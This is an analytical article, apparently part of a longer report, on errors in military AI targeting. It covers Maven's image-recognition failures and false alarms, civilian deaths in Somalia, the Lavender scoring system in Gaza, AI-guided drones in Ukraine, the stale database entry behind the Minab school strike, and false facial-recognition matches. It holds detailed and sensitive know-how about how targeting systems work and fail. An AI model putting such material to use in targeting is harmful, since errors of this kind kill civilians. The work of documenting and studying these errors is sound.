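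The models performed much worse in places that did not resemble their training images. Manson told The Wire China that the scores of models that had worked in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for checking whether a strike had worked. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models. The scores then began to recover.

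The model's scores improved once the developers filled gaps in the training data, which is good evidence that those gaps caused many of the errors. Retraining takes time, so an army using such a model in a new place will meet most of the errors at the start. Military volunteers also labelled early images inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on them.

Retraining did not remove the false alarms. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 incorrect detections. Analysts can discard most of them quickly if they have a clear image and enough time, but the military bought the software to save time. Kraus reports that one officer described approving the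 model's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Maven is hard to compare with human analysts because its developers had no baseline for human performance, and because it searches areas too large for analysts to cover. The software can also prevent deaths. US forces were once about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video.

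The newest public evidence is mostly qualitative. Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected many images of Chinese ships, and has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", and that a splash of seawater on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt tracking. Image models in general have improved greatly since the 2024 figures were published, so those figures may well understate how Maven performs today on familiar terrain. They provide little basis for judging how it would perform on unfamiliar terrain.

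### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, tried to measure Maven's effect from outside the military. The US military had sent the software to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The analysis compares reports of civilian harm from the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts used to calculate the deaths per strike below.

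| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The growth in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from one in seven before Maven (roughly nine strikes) to one in five after (a little over 30). With numbers this small, chance alone would fairly often produce such a rise in the share.

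US strike policy changed at about the same time, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without new software.

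Operators' early rejection of Maven makes a large effect even less likely, at least at first, because the software couldn't cause strikes while nobody used it. Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". The period analysed begins when Maven arrived, not when operators began to rely on it.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the analysis, argues that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, though it does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. Its conclusion about the evidence is fair. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the company's reply, as Bot Mutiny reports it, contains no data.

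A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. Outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. They would also have to agree with the military on the number of deaths. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia.

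On the night of 2 February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify targets. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US admitted the death and sent his family a letter of condolence. Central Command later said there was no indication that AI had been used in the targeting, then that it had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

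Al-Rawi may have been a bystander at a correctly identified target, in which case no model misclassified anything. The military's own reviews are unlikely to settle the question. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

### How Lavender reportedly scored people

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. The officers described a learned model called Lavender, which the army used to find members, including junior ones, of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

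*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that developers trained the model on data about people whom Israeli intelligence already considered militants. The model then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The article also discusses a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, proposed such a machine. The book's examples of useful signals included belonging to a messaging group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

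These signals are weak in a war because civilians who flee bombing change addresses repeatedly, and families share phones or pass them on. A model trained on peacetime behaviour could therefore become less accurate just as the army began to rely on it, much as Maven's desert models failed in snow.

The training labels were another possible source of error. One officer told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers, whom the officer did not regard as militants. A model trained on such examples would tend to give high scores to other civil defence workers, and those scores would count as correct when judged against its training labels.

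The army also had to choose a threshold score for marking people. The number marked varied with this threshold and peaked at about 37,000. During the first weeks of the war, officers had blanket permission to adopt these lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

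Such a check could catch a woman whom the model had marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a militant's brother, a man with the same name as a militant or someone using a militant's old phone. The officers gave all four as examples of errors. An error could also affect a whole household. The Conversation explains that a separate system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family.

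### What an error rate of 10% would mean

The officers told Abraham that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The figure came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people the model had marked. They agreed with its classifications about 90% of the time, and the army then approved Lavender for widespread use.

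If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were marked wrongly, that would be 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and its strikes also killed people who were never on it. About 2.27 million people in Gaza would not have been militants, so an error rate of one in 600 among them would be enough to put roughly 3,700 civilians on the list.

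Sampling error makes the figure somewhat uncertain. For a random sample of *n* people with an observed error rate *p*, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The exact size of the army's sample isn't public. If it included 300 people, the margin of error would be 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 6.6% and 13.4%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

What the staff checked matters more than the size of the sample. They compared the model's output with the army's intelligence files, so if a file linked a phone to the wrong man, the model and the checker could make the same mistake. They were also checking whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. Under the laws of war, working for Hamas as a civilian does not make someone a lawful target.

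The result also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose the army lowered the threshold to mark another 10,000 people, and half of them were marked wrongly, since people with lower scores resemble known militants less. The list would then contain 8,700 errors among 47,000 names, or 19%, although the earlier sample's error rate would still be 10%. To rely on the figure for a whole war, the army would have had to repeat the check whenever it changed the threshold or people's behaviour changed. None of the officers' published accounts describes repeated checks.

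### The Israeli military's denial and later reporting

The Israeli military rejected this account. In statements to +972 Magazine and The Guardian, it said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met international law and the army's stricter directives, and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

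If officers followed these rules, the 10% figure applies to an intermediate list, and analysts would have removed many of the errors before any attack. The military's case is also stronger because the officers are anonymous, the sample has never been published, and those who spent 20 seconds on a target may have been breaking the army's rules.

But all six officers had first-hand experience, and they described the blanket approval as official permission. Later in April 2024, The Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described software, used in Gaza in 2021, that started from known members of a group and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He said that people made the final decisions. His talk is strong evidence that the army had software for predicting membership, but it does not show how carefully officers checked the results in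 2023. Time-stamped records of when officers opened and approved each file could settle that, if the army kept them.

In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about several people whose files contained only one incriminating item, a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. The spreadsheet was a list of about 1,000 students taking exams, and the officer caught the mistake. The example did not come from Lavender specifically, but checking a target's sex would not catch this kind of error.

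Reporting in 2026 has added little about Lavender's accuracy. In March, Airwars repeated the earlier figures and noted that Israel had never officially accepted that it had killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes. The same month, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that AI had let Israel strike faster than its military could responsibly manage. His judgement about the pace of the war does not show how many targets were wrong. Israel has not published an investigation of any error by Lavender, so the 10% figure still rests on the officers' accounts. Reports of wrongful arrests in Gaza concern facial recognition, which is a different task.

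### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine now use image recognition for the last part of the flight. Typically, a pilot selects a target on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the radio link. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that AI has raised the accuracy of Ukrainian strikes from 30–50% to about 80%.

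This appears to measure how often a drone hits what it was aimed at. If the pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one and the drone hits it, the strike counts as accurate. The software can also lose the selected object in smoke or behind a tree and lock on to a similar one nearby. Danylo, a Ukrainian pilot quoted in War Room, accepts AI guidance only after a person has identified the threat. That protects against choosing the wrong target, but not against the software switching targets after the pilot loses the link.

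There appears to be no confirmed public case of an AI-guided drone in Ukraine attacking the wrong target because of its recognition software. One warning comes from a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab school strike, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Maven's part in that strike is disputed. American experience also gives reason to doubt such software. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the US drones she investigated.

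The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. An attack drone usually destroys its computer when it explodes, and the guidance software mostly operates when jamming has cut off the pilot's video. The pilot's recording may therefore show the object he selected but not the one the drone hit. To tell a pilot's mistake from a software error, investigators would need images from the last seconds of the flight, perhaps from a second drone watching the attack.

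## Outdated target data: the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. American target data still listed it as military about ten years after Iran had fenced it off from the base. Maven's image models and Lavender made their mistakes while classifying objects and people, but in Minab people had recorded the classification years earlier.

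The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Most public knowledge of the cause comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The attack and the number of dead

Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when staff learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many parents had not arrived when the first missile hit. A teacher who survived said it hit at around 11:16 and a second missile followed less than a minute later. Iran's education ministry reported three strikes, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

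Airwars (2026) made the most careful count, spending months matching names against independent sources. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Iranian death tolls have varied more. In March officials spoke of at least 175 dead, while state media reported 168. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Some later reports still give the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults, apparently mistaking the old total for a count of children. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports call it a girls' school.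 The prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

### Evidence that the missiles were American

On 8 March the Iranian news agency Mehr published a video of a missile hitting the naval base beside the school, with smoke already rising in the background. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, reports that the New York Times verified the video and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States uses among the countries in the war. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that includes the school, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

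The video does not show a missile hitting the school itself, but any other attacker would have had to hit one building in a cluster that the United States was bombing at about the same time. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had also indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

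President Trump disputed this. On 7 March he told reporters that Iran had hit the school, because its munitions were inaccurate, and two days later he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. No US official has offered evidence for that. In July he said, again without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". Airwars notes that, as of June, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

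The missile does not seem to have strayed from its target either. Barnes and colleagues report that the target data labelled the school building as military, and that officers at Central Command used those data to create the coordinates for the strike. The hit on the school can therefore be explained without a guidance failure, so an investigation would next look for the cause in the data.

### How the school stayed on the target list

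A satellite image from 2013 shows the building as part of the base. By 2016 a fence separated the two. Iran removed the watchtowers near the building and opened three public entrances. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

Iran walled off a clinic on the base between 2022 and 2023, according to Brumfiel (2026), and the attack also hit the pharmacy beside the school. It is unclear whether American planners targeted the clinic separately or whether it was too close to the school to escape damage. If they did target it, their records were out of date for two civilian buildings that had changed use years apart.

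The people who developed targets did not know that the building was a school, although at least one American analyst had noticed. In 2019 an analyst remarked that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database used to develop targets. A letter from 25 senators, in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), gives this account based on press reports. A US official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that the discovery had not spread far enough among military and intelligence staffs.

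A Bloomberg report in July gives the fullest public description of the databases. The Los Angeles Times carried it, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises it. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects intelligence for the armed forces, runs MIDB and is building an automated replacement called MARS. The switch is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had already criticised the long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

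The missing link cannot be the whole explanation, because people reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without updating the database. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had repeatedly "revalidated" the school as a legitimate target. Nobody has said publicly what those reviewers looked at. They may have seen only the database entry, or looked at a picture of a school and taken it for part of a base.

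The age of the imagery gives some reason to suspect the second. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been up for at least three years. The Times's own comparison of the site used an image from 2018. An image from 2019 should therefore have shown the separation too, and a newer picture might not have corrected the mistake unless someone also compared it with an older one or asked what the building was now used for. A reviewer who has been told that a building is military may not ask, much as the crew of Vincennes stopped looking for an airliner once they had heard "F-14".

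Accounts differ on how the old entry described the building. The Decoder describes it as a naval facility, and Bloomberg's later sources describe it as an IRGC facility. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) indicates that the target list identified it as a factory. These could be loose descriptions of a single entry, or the building may have had several entries in different systems. The number of entries matters to investigators because correcting one of several would have left the others in use.

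Three organisations shared responsibility for catching the error. DIA supplied the military label. Central Command turned it into coordinates and was supposed to check what it received. Intelligence officers were expected to update old DIA data with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures. Barnes and colleagues report that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Old entries were likely to survive longer on subjects that fewer people worked on.

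A similar error occurred in 1999, during the war over Kosovo. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin". The case shows that such errors can happen without AI, but it does not rule out that AI played a part in Minab.

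### Warnings and reviews before the attack

Because a building does not move, attackers can check it in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the American system is supposed to do this. Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. A weakness of this procedure is that the software best at finding changes is used only after a person has noticed something wrong.

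Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes one source's remark that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened: "It was obviously old info."

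As CNN's sources describe them, these warnings were about the age of the intelligence, not the possibility that this particular target was a school. Commanders who bypassed them accepted a general risk that some targets were wrong, which is different from attacking despite knowing about the analyst's remark. There is no published evidence so far that anyone who approved the strike had seen the remark.

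Target vetting, which is optional under American doctrine, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not known whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field. By 2017, after the military had concentrated on counterterrorism for years, he could hardly find people to fill targeting posts.

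The military's civilian-protection teams might have asked a different question from the other reviewers, but according to Bloomberg's sources, they did not assess the school site. Michigan Public (2026) reports that these teams, which Hegseth had cut by 90%, help confirm that targets are military and compile lists of places not to attack. Even so, they might not have found the school by checking the official no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew even then that the list was out of date. The cuts stopped the work of updating it.

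### What Maven contributed

Most of the disagreement about AI's role comes from four sets of statements. EconoTimes relays the two later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the claim | What they said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | US officials, to Barnes and colleagues | New technology was an unlikely cause, and the strike probably reflected a common human error in war |
| 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, to Albergotti | People had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school |
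| September | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review, to Bloomberg | Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much |
| 23 October | David Petraeus, a retired general, giving his own opinion | AI helped with the targeting, but a person made the final decision |

All four can be true. The sources in March mainly explained where the wrong label came from, and nobody has since claimed that software generated it. Bloomberg's sources described what happened afterwards, when Maven recommended the site as the IRGC facility listed in military records. They did not say that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, so their account is also consistent with Petraeus's opinion.

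Bloomberg's September account deserves more weight on Maven's role. The officials who spoke to The New York Times called their findings preliminary, and Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in a review that lasted much longer, but they too were anonymous. Supporters of military AI had reason to blame the analysts in March, and officers whose decisions were under review may later have wanted to shift some of the blame to a program. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the text, which lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The Pentagon has published no such finding.

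Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can take in far more information than people can and even an internet search would have found the school. This is plausible for a program designed to look for contradictions. But if Bloomberg's sources are right that Maven recommended the site while military records still had the old label, the argument does not apply to Maven as the military used it in February.

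Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had relied on Maven to flag stale data. That would be a form of automation bias, in which people trust a machine to perform a check that it does not perform. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, which is reasonable for the entries themselves, since DIA maintained them. But that does not settle whether Maven should have shown users how old an entry was, or what the company and the military had told users to expect.

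The public accounts of the warnings are not fully consistent. CNN's sources said that the target-development platform displayed warnings about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's said that some staff expected Maven to provide them. It isn't clear whether the platform and Maven were the same system. If the warnings appeared in one program and the recommendations in another, an officer working in Maven may never have seen the warnings. If both appeared in the same program, officers could hardly have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. Recordings or logs of the screens would show where the warnings appeared.

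Less is known about the language model in the system, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Barnes and colleagues, Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Albergotti adds that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. None of these accounts links Claude to the choice of the school.

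Maven's speed may have mattered as much as its recommendation. Bloomberg's sources said it cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Preparing lists faster does not make checking them faster. People could have used the time saved for more checking, but by CNN's account, commanders used it to attack sooner.

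### What would have prevented the strike

An accurate database would almost certainly have saved the school. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. An accurate database would also protect other buildings that have changed use, so the outdated entry meets both tests for a root cause. But keeping the database current is a goal, and investigators still have to find out why nobody achieved it. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have helped only if someone had then been required to act on the analyst's remark. Later reviewers had chances to correct the entry and did not. The more useful correction is probably a rule that suspends a target when anyone records a doubt about it, until a named person resolves the doubt. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures existed for reporting such doubts and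 for reviewing a target afterwards, but no public answer is known.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute at most, whereas the United States chose when to start this war and, according to the senators, spent weeks planning it. The 2019 remark had existed for about seven years. If re-verifying a target took two hours, a figure invented for illustration, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. DIA and the geospatial agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Commanders could also have postponed the targets with the oldest data and attacked the rest. This might have left some real military sites in use for longer, but a fixed building on a naval base could still have been attacked later.

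An additional reviewer who had only the database entry and the no-strike list would probably have approved the target, as others had, but one who compared images from 2013 and 2026 would have seen a fence, new entrances and a playground. A civilian-harm specialist, whose job was to look for civilians, was more likely than most to make that comparison. The lack of such a review is therefore a strong contributing factor. It is harder to call it a root cause, because the military already had reviewers, and another with the same outdated information would have changed little.

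Software that looked for inconsistencies might have done better than any of these people, because it could have checked every target. Experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Warnings are less useful when most of them are false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a list contains 1,000 targets, of which five have become civilian buildings. A warning about old data appears on 400 targets, including all five. Only one warning in 80 points to a civilian building, and commanders in a hurry will soon learn to ignore them. A comparison with public maps finds four of the five and wrongly flags 20 other targets. One in six of these warnings is right, and analysts can examine all 24 sites in a day. The comparison misses one civilian building, however, so it could not replace the other checks.

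A specific warning would also have been harder to bypass. An officer can tell himself that most old entries are still correct, but would find it much harder to approve a target that the screen describes as a possible school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

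TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published in November, describes a new focus on civilian protection in Palantir's dealings with Washington. The obvious test for any new safeguard in Maven is to run it on the February target list, with the imagery and public information available then. A safeguard that flagged the school and 30 other sites would have been useful, but if it flagged 600 others, commanders might have bypassed it too.

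It is less certain that the strike depended on Maven. The site was apparently on a list that planners had kept for years, and they might have attacked it without the software's recommendation. But the timing greatly affected the number of deaths. Iran closed its schools on the morning of the attack, so the same strike a day later would probably have hit an almost empty building, as would one a few hours earlier, at night. If Maven's ranking moved the site into the first day's strikes, the software may have contributed to most of the deaths even though it did not cause the misclassification.

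Investigators could test this by comparing the first day's list with any plan made before officers used Maven. They would also need the software's logs, to see how highly it ranked the site, and the times when each officer opened and approved the file.

### The delayed inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command and has not released the general's name. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

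Cohen reports that by early July the military had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment that normally follows a strike. The first two stages establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. CNN's sources said it was unprecedented not to order this stage for a noteworthy strike like the one on Minab.

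The official said that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the inquiry should not involve agencies that might have had a part in the strike. The concern about involvement is fair in DIA's case, because DIA had supplied the label and would have been examining its own work. But one of CNN's sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead together, with DIA's analysis treated as evidence rather than a verdict. The sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment by DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

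CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. An outdated entry for one building is a reason to check other entries of the same age, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did so.

Congress has pressed for the findings since March, when more than 120 Democratic members asked Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran. Lawmakers again demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A letter from 25 senators asked for the complete report, an unclassified version, a briefing and a plan to prevent a recurrence, all by 20 July. Kaine set a deadline of 14 August for answers to his questions. Some Republicans were also dissatisfied, including Mike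 Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees. He told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He may be right that some details will stay uncertain, such as what each reviewer saw in past years, but the Pentagon could still publish who supplied the label, which warnings the software displayed and who bypassed them. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described the operation in less than a month. The Minab case involves a longer history and more agencies, which could justify a slower final report but hardly explains the lack of an interim one.

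Without waiting for the Pentagon, the UN mission found that two American cruise missiles had hit the school. It also found reasonable grounds for classing the attack as the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which is more serious than carelessness. An honest mistake about what a building is can be a defence to this charge, so it matters what commanders knew. The defence is weaker if they approved targets after repeated warnings that the data were severely out of date, though the warnings did not name the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) relies instead on the duty of armed forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, which applies even when nobody meant to attack a school. The organisation considers it clear that the US military did not take such precautions.

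Iran has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. If a case went ahead, it could bring out documents, but submitting evidence does not mean that a court will hear the case.

On 13 October Jason Crow, a member of the House of Representatives, asked Hegseth for a publication date by 26 October. On 15 October Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had not released its findings. It is not known to have released any of them in the first days of December.

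## Wrong identities and false alarms: facial recognition and gun detection

In Minab, a building was still identified by an old description. Facial recognition software can match a face to the wrong name, and that name may be linked to a warrant, an immigration file or a place on a wanted list. Soldiers, police and border officers all use such software. The police cases are much better documented than the military ones, largely because people arrested by mistake could go to court. Gun-detection cameras can misidentify what someone is holding, and of their false alarms, the one at Kenwood High School has the best-known causes.

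### How a face search works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A model then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, none of which has a plain meaning such as the width of the nose. Developers train the model on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not.

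To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates *a* and *b*. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Identical templates score 1, and the templates of unrelated people usually score far lower. The score measures how similar the templates are, not the probability that both pictures show the same person.

A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Police trying to name an unknown person run a one-to-many search, in which the software compares one image with every photograph in a database and ranks the results. Some systems list only candidates who score above a threshold. Others return a fixed number of candidates however low they score, so a search produces names even when the person is not in the database.

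A threshold helps, but large databases weaken it. Suppose that a photograph of a stranger has a chance *f* of scoring above the threshold. If the person sought is absent from a database of *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

The table uses an invented *f* of one in a million, which would be excellent for a passport gate.

| Photographs compared | Strangers expected above the threshold | Chance of at least one false match |
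|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | One in a million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true, since a database may contain brothers or several photographs of one man. Operators can raise the threshold as the database grows, but the software will then miss more real matches, especially when the pictures are poor.

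A bigger database also contains closer lookalikes. An officer who checks the top candidate by eye will often see a real resemblance, because the software picked that face out of millions for looking similar. The officer's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct match than it seems.

### Checkpoints in Gaza

Israel began using a facial recognition program in Gaza in late 2023 to look for hostages taken in the Hamas attack of 7 October. During its ground offensive, it increasingly used the program to find people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups, according to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database. Military intelligence ran the program with software from Corsight, an Israeli company, and with Google Photos. Google learned of this only when the reporter, Sheera Frenkel, asked it for comment, according to WRVO (2024).

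The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, cites a November 2023 UN report that displaced Palestinians had to show their identity papers and undergo what looked like a face scan. Corsight advertises that its software works with less than half of a face visible. But an image with half the face hidden contains less information for any model to use, and the Israeli army has not published an error rate for its checkpoints. One officer told The New York Times that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

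The best-known detainee is the poet Mosab Abu Toha. According to L'Orient Today's *Israel is using facial recognition in Gaza*, the program identified him at a checkpoint and soldiers pulled him aside for interrogation, although he had no ties to armed groups. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* adds that soldiers allegedly beat him during two days of interrogation, and that the army called it a "mistake" when he was released.

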